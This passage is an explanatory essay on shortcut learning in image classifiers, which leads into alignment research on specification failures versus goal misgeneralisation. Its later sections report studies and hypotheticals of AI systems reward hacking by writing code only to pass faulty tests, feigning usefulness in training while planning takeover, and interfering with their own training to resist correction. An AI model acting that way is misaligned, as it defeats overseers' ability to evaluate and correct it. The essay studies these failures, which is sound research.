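$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058.$$

Even if the classifier makes no errors in a row of the table, the owner can be 95% confident only that its error rate on such photos is below about 6%. If the library has 10,000 photos of other dogs, a 6% error rate would put 600 of them in Rex's album. To lower the limit to 1%, she would need to test 299 such photos and the classifier would have to get them all right.

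Small groups can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If its true accuracy is 90% on all six combinations, the lowest of the six scores will average about 84% by chance. A score of zero on one combination is clear evidence of a fault, but a score a few points below the others may not be.

### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

Researchers often summarise such a test by its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group. To study this measure, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds collection for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the land birds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appeared on each background, so there were enough pictures to measure accuracy on the rare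 combinations.

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy but only 60.0% in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group in the average by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a classifier could get 40% of them wrong and lose only about half a percentage point from its average.

They also tried *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), a training method that reduces the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest. If P_g is the distribution of photos in group g, f is the classifier and ℓ is the loss, it looks for the classifier that minimises

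$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr].$$

The table gives the test results on Waterbirds. The "strong penalty" discourages large internal weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training pictures.

| Training | Average, ordinary | Worst group, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fits every training picture | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
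| With a strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the bottom row, the two methods differ by less than a point on average but by almost 80 points in the worst group. Group DRO worked best when the network could not memorise the exceptions. A network that already fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so the method has little to correct.

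Group DRO needs someone to record each training picture's group, although the groups don't have to be exactly right. In the CelebA photos, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% with ordinary training. So an owner who suspected the season rather than the snow might still benefit. But her first album contains no photos of Rex on grass, and no training method can reduce the loss on an empty group.

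A classifier's accuracy on a group can also miss failures on some kinds of image within it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested classifiers after changing the make-up of the smallest group, for example by using a different mix of bird species. Before the change, an earlier method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but after it PDE's fell by about 34.7%. The owner would face the same problem if her classifier had learned to reject the neighbour's husky but no other huskies.

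### Classifiers that tie and then diverge

Group tests can also separate classifiers that an ordinary test can't. D'Amour and colleagues call tests of this kind *stress tests* and describe three types. A stratified test compares groups within a test set, as the crossed test does. A shifted test uses pictures from a different source or deliberately altered pictures. A contrastive test changes one thing in a picture, for example by pasting Rex from a snowy photo onto a lawn, and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

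"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was little help in predicting its score on the altered pictures.

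The copies also labeled individual pictures differently. Two copies typically gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of 113 kinds of object. On ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions, the rate was 50.9%. Copies of a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection differed less often, but their rate also rose, from 9.4% on ImageNet to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

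Medical classifiers showed a similar pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photos from a type of camera that was not used for the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these photos than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also differed in how well they performed on particular skin types, although this evidence was weaker because some groups were small.

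If the owner retrains her program on the same photos, the new copy may fail the crossed test even if the old one passed, so she needs to test the copy she will use. Training several copies would also help her find the cause of a failure. If all of them fail on photos of Rex on grass, the album or the training method probably favours snow. If only some fail, the photos allow a copy to learn either Rex or snow, and which one it learns depends on chance.

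### Finding groups that nobody has named

A crossed test requires someone to name the suspected shortcuts, and it grows quickly with each one. Adding two phones to the Rex test doubles it to 12 combinations and 600 photos. With ten yes-or-no features besides the dog, the test would need 3,072 combinations and 153,600 photos.

A program can look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes instead of testing every combination. Researchers call this *slice discovery*, where a slice is a group of pictures with something in common. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which applies it to medical images, defines an *error slice* as a group of pictures that share an attribute and have a much higher error rate than pictures of the same category without it. If the classifier missed Rex far more often in photos taken on grass than in other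 photos of him, the photos on grass would be an error slice.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts named properties, such as a bird's size, and then chooses a category from those predictions alone. The method collects the held-out pictures that the network got wrong, finds the properties that most affect the network's answers to them, and groups the pictures by their predicted values for those properties. To explain each group, it changes one property at a time and notes which changes would move a picture out of the group.

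They tested the method on datasets with known faults. For each known failing group, they took the best-matching group the method had found and counted how many of its ten most typical pictures belonged to the failing group. On Waterbirds, the average was 83%, compared with 62% for Domino, an earlier method applied to the same network. On a collection where cats were usually indoors and dogs outdoors, the average was 91%, compared with 86% for Domino.

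CB-SLICE also explained one fault in Waterbirds in more detail. The network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. In one group of mistakes, the network wrongly predicted that the bird was medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so this prediction, together with a lake in the background, pushed the network towards "waterbird". A crossed test of birds and backgrounds would have shown that land birds on water were a problem, but not that size was involved.

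However, Konforti and colleagues had included the background in the list of properties. Their method can find which listed feature causes trouble, but it may miss a feature that isn't on the list. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing tests of slice discovery mostly use simple shortcuts in collections such as Waterbirds and CelebA, whose faults researchers already know. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a method can find a fault nobody has suspected.

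These methods also work only if there are mistakes to group, and the snow classifier makes none on the owner's held-out photos. She would first have to add photos from another season or another person's library, even if she didn't know what was wrong with her own.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Someone also has to work out what the pictures in each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photos, without planting any faults. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photos, each showing the same kind of object, and described where they thought the network did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the network's mistakes.

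The researchers checked each description against other photos that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points lower than on photos of that object in general.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because some didn't match enough photos.

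Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos in a group from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the groups from those programs. This can happen because the programs are designed to pick out mistakes. If a network misses 10% of trains in every kind of weather, a program could still collect 20 missed trains that happen to be in snow. Someone looking at them would conclude that the network can't recognise trains in snow, although it recognises them just as well in snow as in other weather.

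Three students also looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Users of such programs should therefore treat the groups as suggestions and test each one on new photos, including some the classifier may get right.

### Generating and editing pictures

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the training photos without waiting for the classifier to make mistakes. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress each picture to 10 or 32 numbers and rebuild it. They looked for the numbers that differed most between categories. To see what one of these numbers meant, they varied it while holding the others fixed, rebuilt the picture at each value, and showed the series to a person.

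In lemon photos sorted by quality, one number controlled the zoom. The bad lemons tended to appear in close-ups and the good ones further away, a coincidence the researchers believe nobody had reported before. In chest X-rays, the patient's position helped predict which ones showed COVID-19. In each of the six collections they tried, a person could find the shortcut by checking only the three most predictive numbers.

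The program can detect that zoom predicts quality, but a person still has to recognize that zoom is irrelevant to whether a lemon is good. The method can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a particular classifier uses it. It also separates features well only if they vary independently. In the owner's album, Rex and snow always appear together, so the same number might well represent both, and changing it would turn a rebuilt picture of a husky on snow into one of another dog on grass.

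Another test looks for edits that change the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" for a photo of Rex on snow. An image generator makes a small change that switches the output to "no", and the owner judges whether the picture still shows Rex. If the generator has only turned the snow into grass, she has found a shortcut. Bender and colleagues proposed in 2025 to add such a picture to the training set with its original label and continue training. They recommend choosing between versions of the classifier by the share of edits the person accepts as real changes of category, rather than by accuracy on held-out photos.

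Checking edits one at a time is slow. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a faster method in which a person makes one decision for each kind of edit. The method starts with a dictionary of visual features that another network has already learned. A program changes each feature separately, generates the pictures, and ranks the features by how often changing them reverses the classifier's answer. It also checks that each edit changed the intended feature.

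They tried this on a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photos to tell freight cars from passenger cars, using a dictionary of 6,144 features. Searching for the features that responded most strongly to these photos turned up one for trains in general, which explained nothing about the classifier's decisions. Ranking features by their effect on the answer turned up railway tracks, with 40 edits that reversed the answer, and graffiti. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The edited pictures also showed that the feature's automatically generated name, "tracks", was misleading, because the feature responded to a central view down a receding track rather than to rails anywhere in the picture.

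The researchers then retrained the classifier to ignore this feature. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of car and track rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors. This was a small fault in a good classifier, so it was a more realistic test than most planted shortcuts.

The owner could probably use such a tool to find snow, since a general dictionary is likely to have a feature for it, though it is much less likely to have one for Rex. To show that the classifier had learned "husky", the tool would have to turn Rex into a different husky without changing the "yes" answer. Testing the classifier on a photo of a real husky other than Rex would be simpler and more reliable.

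### What heatmaps can and cannot reveal

The most familiar way to look for a shortcut is a heatmap of the image areas that seem to have influenced the classifier's answer most. Similar explanations helped people notice the snow in the husky and wolf study, but snow is easy to see and name. Later experiments tested how well these methods work when the reviewer doesn't already suspect the shortcut.

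Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on pictures in which one category always carried a planted signal: a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to pictures from other categories, and counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the category that had carried the signal in training. They also trained normal classifiers, which switched less than 10% of the time.

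They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals but not the other. The table gives the median answers for the faulty classifiers.

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
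| Answers only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The training pictures with most influence on the answer | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had been warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected a faulty classifier. These scores measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user supplies, so someone has to think of the tag before the method can test for it.

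Heatmaps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for dog-breed classifiers that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for classifiers that did not. Because these ranges overlap, a highlighted tag was very weak evidence that the classifier used it.

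Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, suggest a reason. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. The researchers measured how often the networks rated a random dog photo more likely than a random cat photo to show a dog. The rate was 92% on new photos with the same pattern of watermarks, but 79% when watermarks were equally common on cat and dog photos.

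Five widely used heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, even for networks trained on photos without watermarks. Whether the test photo had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the heatmaps gave to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training accounted for at most 3%. The heatmaps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly highlight whatever stands out in the picture. Their experiment did not include LIME, which hides parts of the picture, so the result may not apply to it.

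Other evidence is more favourable to heatmaps. *ViG-Bias* (2024) studied classifiers meant to recognise blond hair. When the usual link between hair colour and the shortcut failed, the heatmaps overlapped more with the face and less with the hair. But the researchers already knew which region to check.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, then trained another program to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the signal was a small square in simple pictures of shapes, the program was right 80% of the time from heatmaps and 89% from lists of influential training pictures. It also did better than chance when the signal was faint noise spread over the whole picture.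 So the explanations contained information about the shortcut that people often could not see. However, the researchers needed many networks that they already knew to be faulty or sound to extract it.

Some shortcuts have no location for a heatmap to highlight. Müller and colleagues found that heatmaps for a CelebA classifier highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which all seem reasonable, but didn't reveal that the classifier was using gender. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also describes complex shortcuts as hard to detect with standard explanation tools. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that heatmaps helped people choose the better of several models, though the study was small and didn't test shortcuts.

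Whether or not a heatmap highlights snow, the owner should test the classifier on photos of Rex on grass before deciding if it relies on snow.

### Putting the tests in order

A practical procedure for the owner would be:

1. Write down the rules that could fit her training labels, including any that a heatmap or a search for failing groups suggests.
2. For each rule, collect photos on which it would give a different answer from hers.
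3. Label these photos herself, before seeing the classifier's answers.
4. Run the classifier and look at its accuracy on each group of photos separately.
5. If a group fails, add photos of that kind to the training set, retrain, and repeat the test with new photos.

The second step gives her the same kinds of photos that a program would choose to ask her about. She has to label them herself because a stranger wouldn't recognise Rex. She does this before seeing the classifier's answers so that they don't influence her judgement of borderline photos.

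The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for adding unusual examples to training. It is mainly about teaching AI systems to make ethical decisions, but uses a program that recognises forks as an analogy. If the program has trained only on forks with three to five tines, it may well fail on one with two. The essay recommends including such cases and deciding beforehand how the program should classify them, since people may not agree that a two-tined object is a fork. It also recommends varying things that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting. For Rex, the unusual cases would be other huskies, and the variation that shouldn't matter would be the season.

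According to the essay, it is unclear how much this would help. Someone still has to think of the unusual cases, and a network may just memorise them. New photos can also introduce new coincidences. If the owner photographs Rex on grass on one afternoon, when he is wearing a red collar, the classifier may learn to look for the collar.

She therefore can't judge the retrained classifier on the photos she has just added. In the Waterbirds experiment, the ordinary network classified every training picture correctly, including those in the rare groups, but only 60.0% of the test pictures in its worst group. Reusing a test set also gives misleading scores, even if none of its photos are used in training. Suppose the owner trains ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 90% on photos of Rex on grass, and keeps the one that does best on the same 50 photos. If their errors are independent, the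 winner will score about 96% on average, although it is no better than the others. To get a fair estimate, she has to keep some photos aside and test on them only once, after she has chosen a version.

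## The dispute over whether the specification or the generalisation failed

If the crossed test shows that the classifier has learned to recognise snow rather than her dog, the owner may wonder whether she set the wrong task or the program learned the wrong thing from the right task. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, debate the same question about much more capable systems.

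If the training objective itself rewards something unintended, AI safety researchers call the failure *outer misalignment* or misspecification. A system that exploits such a flaw is *specification gaming*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate. If the objective is sound but the trained system pursues something else, the failure is *inner misalignment* or *goal misgeneralisation*. Many writers now use these last two terms interchangeably, although the original definition of inner alignment covered only systems that had learned to run their own optimisation process.

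### The agent that ignored the coin

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin.

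"Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all fit the training levels equally well, just as "Rex" and "snow" both fit the owner's album. To tell the last two goals apart, the researchers made it possible to pass through the end wall, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned "go right" and the critic had learned "go to the wall", neither of which was the intended goal.

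The raw scores could easily hide this failure. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because an agent can run into the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This is more encouraging than the result for Puli and colleagues' linear model, probably because that model could memorise the exceptions to its shortcut, while the game had far too many levels for the agent to do the same.

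Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to be optimising a different reward. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a *capability* failure instead. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ: that it was pursuing some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and, on average,

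$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

They tried this on a small grid. The calculated probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 when the path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.067 when it got stuck after the starting point moved.

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) apply the term to any learning system. In one case, which involved no reward, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values Gopher had to ask for. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "always ask something first".

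### Applying the two diagnoses to Rex

Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two failures apart by how well the system's unintended behaviour scores on the reward it was trained with. If it scores highly, the reward was misspecified, and if it scores poorly, the system misgeneralised. For a classifier, the equivalent is to ask how the person who labelled the training photos would have labelled the new one.

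| Training photos and what the classifier learned | New photo | Classifier's answer | Labeller's mark | Owner's wish | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative marked every husky "yes"; it learned "husky" | Neighbour's husky on grass | yes | yes | no | specification |
| The owner's marks are right, but Rex is always on snow; it learned "snow" | Rex on grass | no | yes | yes | generalisation |
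| The same album plus six exceptions; it still relies on snow | Rex on grass | no | yes | yes | generalisation |

Both failures can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. A snow detector learned from the relative's labels would accept the neighbour's husky on snow, as the relative would, but it would also accept a beagle on snow, which the relative would reject.

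People could reasonably dispute the middle row. Some might blame generalisation because the owner never gave a wrong mark. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* regards the coin agent's goal as correctly specified because the agent earned a reward if and only if it got the coin. The owner likewise marked a photo "yes" if and only if it showed Rex. Others might blame the specification, since the owner also chose the only 100 photos the program received, and nothing in them ruled out snow as the thing to detect.

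Two papers from 2025 classify this kind of gap differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to an *incorrect* specification and goal misgeneralisation to an *underspecified* one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that goal *misspecification* is often due to under-specification. The papers may not mean quite the same thing by underspecification, but Rex's album could count as goal misgeneralisation under the first and goal misspecification under the second.

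The album with six exceptions is a clearer case of bad generalisation. Its photos rule out snow, so if the classifier relies on snow anyway, the training method must be at least partly responsible.

### Shah's quiz

In 2023 Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the Gopher example, argued that most researchers' intuitions about "outer" and "inner" misalignment are confused. Shah had given more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz. In its first scenario, an AI system writes software changes and earns a reward whenever human programmers accept one. During training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After deployment, the system builds farms where people are forced to accept useless changes all day. The second scenario adds that the system had noticed it was in training, and wrote useful code only to trick people while it planned to take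 over.

A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds information to the first, so the first cannot be clearly outer misalignment if the second is clearly inner.

One reader defended the majority's answers, saying that "outer" was a fair guess given only the first scenario, because the reader thought deception was possible but less likely than an ordinary outer failure. Shah replied that this made sense for someone who counts the choice of training situations as part of outer alignment, but doubted that more than one person in the survey did. If outer alignment does include that choice, Rex's snowy album would be a specification failure.

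Shah considered several ways to make the distinction precise, one of which uses the same three specifications as Rudner and Toner. A gap between the ideal and design specifications is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed specifications is inner misalignment. In the quiz, though, the design specification could be "useful code, as judged by a programmer" or "code that a programmer would accept", and these differ on the farms. To choose between them, we would need to know what rewards people would have given in situations that never came up. The table above depends on such hypothetical marks. They are easy to supply for Rex, because the owner would recognise him on grass, but can be hard to supply in other cases. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, would explain how to rob a grocery store. Its trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of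 harmlessness, and its developers guessed that some raters would have scored such an answer highly and others would not.

Shah agreed with another reader's more basic objection that it makes little sense to classify the failure by a mark nobody gave, because that mark had no effect on the trained system.

A second approach is to check whether the feedback on the *actual* training data was bad, which avoids most of these hypothetical marks. All the owner's marks were right, so by this test her classifier generalised badly. The test also shows what to fix. A wider range of photos would help the owner, who has no marks to correct, while the relative's album needs its marks corrected.

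The diagnosis still depends on what counts as bad feedback. If good feedback only has to reward right answers, the owner's feedback was good and the failure was one of generalisation. If it must also withhold reward from right answers reached for the wrong reasons, every "yes" that rewarded the classifier for detecting snow was bad feedback, and the same album is a case of specification failure. Mixed cases are also hard to classify, because nothing determines how much of the feedback must be wrong to change the diagnosis.

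Shah therefore generally advises against sorting failures into specification and generalisation failures, while accepting the coin agent as a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. The distinction is more useful for planning. Developers can decide what good feedback is and find a way to provide it, then look for new situations in which the system would go wrong and fix those failures.

### Causes, and the choice of training situations

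Richard Ngo, whose essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) came before Shah's quiz, prefers to keep several definitions and switch between them. The simplest definition compares the system's behaviour in a new environment with the original reward, as Langosco and colleagues do. Ngo objects that when the new environment is very different, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it.

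Ngo's next definition classifies failures by their cause, either wrong rewards in training or *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a learner generalise one way and not another. One could measure how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. In the relative's album, correcting ten marks would remove the advantage that "husky" has over "Rex". The owner's album has no marks to correct, so by this definition the cause is inductive bias. But Ngo's two causes leave out the choice of photos, and blaming the training method seems a little unfair, because nothing in the owner's album would have led even a method with no preference for snow to rule snow out.

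Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) focus on that choice in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. They call a maze *distinguishing* if the mouse can miss the cheese by going to the corner.

Suppose the reward for each maze is between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training mazes are distinguishing. The average reward of a mouse that always goes to the corner is then at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best behaviour, so suppose it can return any behaviour whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may return the mouse that goes to the corner. In Rex's album with six exceptions, α is 6/106, or about 5.7%, so a training method that allows 6% errors could return the snow rule.

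The paper proposes a different objective based on *regret*, the difference between the reward that the best possible behaviour π′ would earn in a situation θ and the reward that the system's behaviour π earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Training then minimises the largest regret across situations. The snow rule's average error on the 106 photos is small, but it misclassifies every photo of Rex on grass, all of which the Rex rule gets right, so its regret there is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that behaviour within ε of the best on this objective stays within ε of the best however the mix of situations changes. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods that search for high-regret situations were more robust than ordinary training, but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

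The guarantee covers only situations that training can include and reliably reward, so the method, like group DRO, would not help with the owner's first album. The paper calls the problem goal misgeneralisation, but its remedy is to choose better training situations, which is the designer's job.

### Whether "misgeneralisation" is the right word

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares objects to the term and describes two AI systems that both seem to make people happy during training. One has a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, and it eventually locks everyone in cells and heavily doses them with opiates. The other has a mixture of desires, such as for energy and memory, but doesn't pursue happiness at all. Its desires happen to produce pleasant behaviour in training and stop doing so once the system becomes more capable.

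According to Soares, these problems need different solutions. For the system with the distorted concept, people have to make its idea of happiness match theirs even in extreme cases. For the system with mixed desires, they first have to make it care about one particular concept. Soares thinks "misgeneralisation" fits the mixed desires especially badly, because that system had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. Soares also worries that lumping the problems together encourages people to expect smarter systems to solve both because they will know what we mean by "happiness", even though a system can know what we mean without caring about it.

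One commenter defended the term with the husky classifier, which seems to detect huskies until it is shown one without snow. On this view, the goal that misgeneralises is the one an observer would use to predict the system's behaviour, whatever happens inside it. This is a good reply to Soares's point about the missing concept, because we can say that the classifier misgeneralised without claiming that it ever represented huskies. But this usage doesn't separate the two problems, since a classifier that represents Rex slightly wrongly and one that combines snow, camera and season may give the same wrong answer.

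A contributor to the coin paper drew the line differently, arguing that if the designers rewarded the system for making people happy and it does so with opiates, the failure is misspecification because the system still scores well on its training objective. On this view, only the system with mixed desires misgeneralised. The contributor also admitted that the paper's definition is flawed, partly because it extends the reward function beyond the situations used in training.

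Another commenter objected that "misgeneralisation" suggests there is one natural, correct way to generalise, when it may only mean that the programmer disliked the result. They suggested "malgeneralisation", but worried that people would take it to imply malice. Someone replied that programmers routinely say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they had planned.

One of Langosco and colleagues' other experiments supports the objection. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Nothing in its training had established whether colour or shape mattered, and the researchers count this as misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines.

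### Turner's case against the split

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the plan of writing an objective that captures what people want and then training a system to pursue only that objective. If we train a diamond-making system to seek high scores from an evaluator that judges how many diamonds each plan would produce, the system will look for plans that the evaluator overrates. The evaluator would therefore need to have no exploitable mistakes, and Turner thinks building such an evaluator may be harder than alignment itself.

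Turner prefers to compare the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. The signal doesn't have to describe the goal if it produces the right patterns of computation in the model. This fits the Rex case quite well, because the owner only needs photos that make the classifier learn Rex's markings and build, not a definition of Rex that would hold up against every trick photo. In the earlier two-feature calculation, each correct mark strengthened snow three times as much as Rex's shape, as we would expect on Turner's view.

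Turner's argument is stronger against the plan than against using the distinction for diagnosis, because the owner would still need to know whether to correct the labels or collect more photos. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends the distinction because the technical remedies for bad specifications tend to differ from those for bad generalisation, although the two problems often interact.

A 2025 experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave Turner some support. Ariana Azarbal, Turner and a colleague gave a language model programming problems with a faulty test and instructions that encouraged it to cheat by writing code just to pass the test. They kept only the honest solutions, along with the reasoning that led to them, and trained models on these without the instructions. GPT-4o then cheated more than before. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less, but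 still more than it did after training that kept the instructions.

Half of the written reasoning mentioned the tests, and 32% included an intention to pass them. Turner concluded that training had reinforced both the answers and the reasons behind them. One commenter replied that researchers had worried well before Turner's work about systems earning rewards for the wrong reasons. Another pointed out that the training text included the reasoning, so the models may simply have learned to write more about tests. That would not show that training also reinforces the hidden computation behind an answer. Training on the solutions alone would help settle this, and Azarbal agreed that it would be worth trying. A photo classifier writes no reasoning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Rex.

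### What a classifier can show about systems with goals

The training data was ambiguous for both Rex's classifier and the coin agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore compare goal misgeneralisation to shortcut learning, with goals in place of simpler rules. The comparison is weaker when applied to what a system does with the wrong interpretation.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of goal and failures of ability are hard to separate in classifiers. The coin agent kept its skills, because it dodges enemies all the way to the wrong place. But if Rex's classifier rejects him on grass, one could say either that it competently detects snow or that it is bad at recognising dogs. Ngo also defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that the system uses to value them. Under this definition, a system without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned,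 and the snow classifier is presumably such a system.

A classifier also doesn't try to preserve its interpretation of the labels. It gives the same answer to the same photo in a test and in use, so a good crossed test will expose a wrong interpretation. Rex's classifier may memorise six exceptions, but it can't prevent the owner from adding sixty more. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues describe a possible future system that pursues an unwanted goal but knows it will be penalised for showing this. It would therefore behave just like the intended system during training, and might pass the equivalent of a crossed test in the same way. A reader of Ngo's essay added that such a system might interfere with its own training to cancel any correction.

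In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI systems. The 2026 edition lists it alongside misspecification as one of the ways misalignment can arise, but still uses the coin example to illustrate it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that common definitions of misalignment require only goals or behaviour that people did not intend or want. Both the coin agent and the snow classifier could qualify as misaligned. The claim that AI will disempower humanity would need a much stronger definition, such as valuing a goal so highly that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

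*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how the stronger kind might develop. Flawed rewards would reinforce habits such as gaining influence and hiding bad behaviour. These habits would generalise into a long-term goal, which a system able to plan would pursue in new situations. The paper describes flawed rewards as very common and planning as very likely. The least certain step is the one from misgeneralisation to long-term goals, which the paper rates from very unlikely to plausible. Nobody had observed this step when the paper came out in April 2025.
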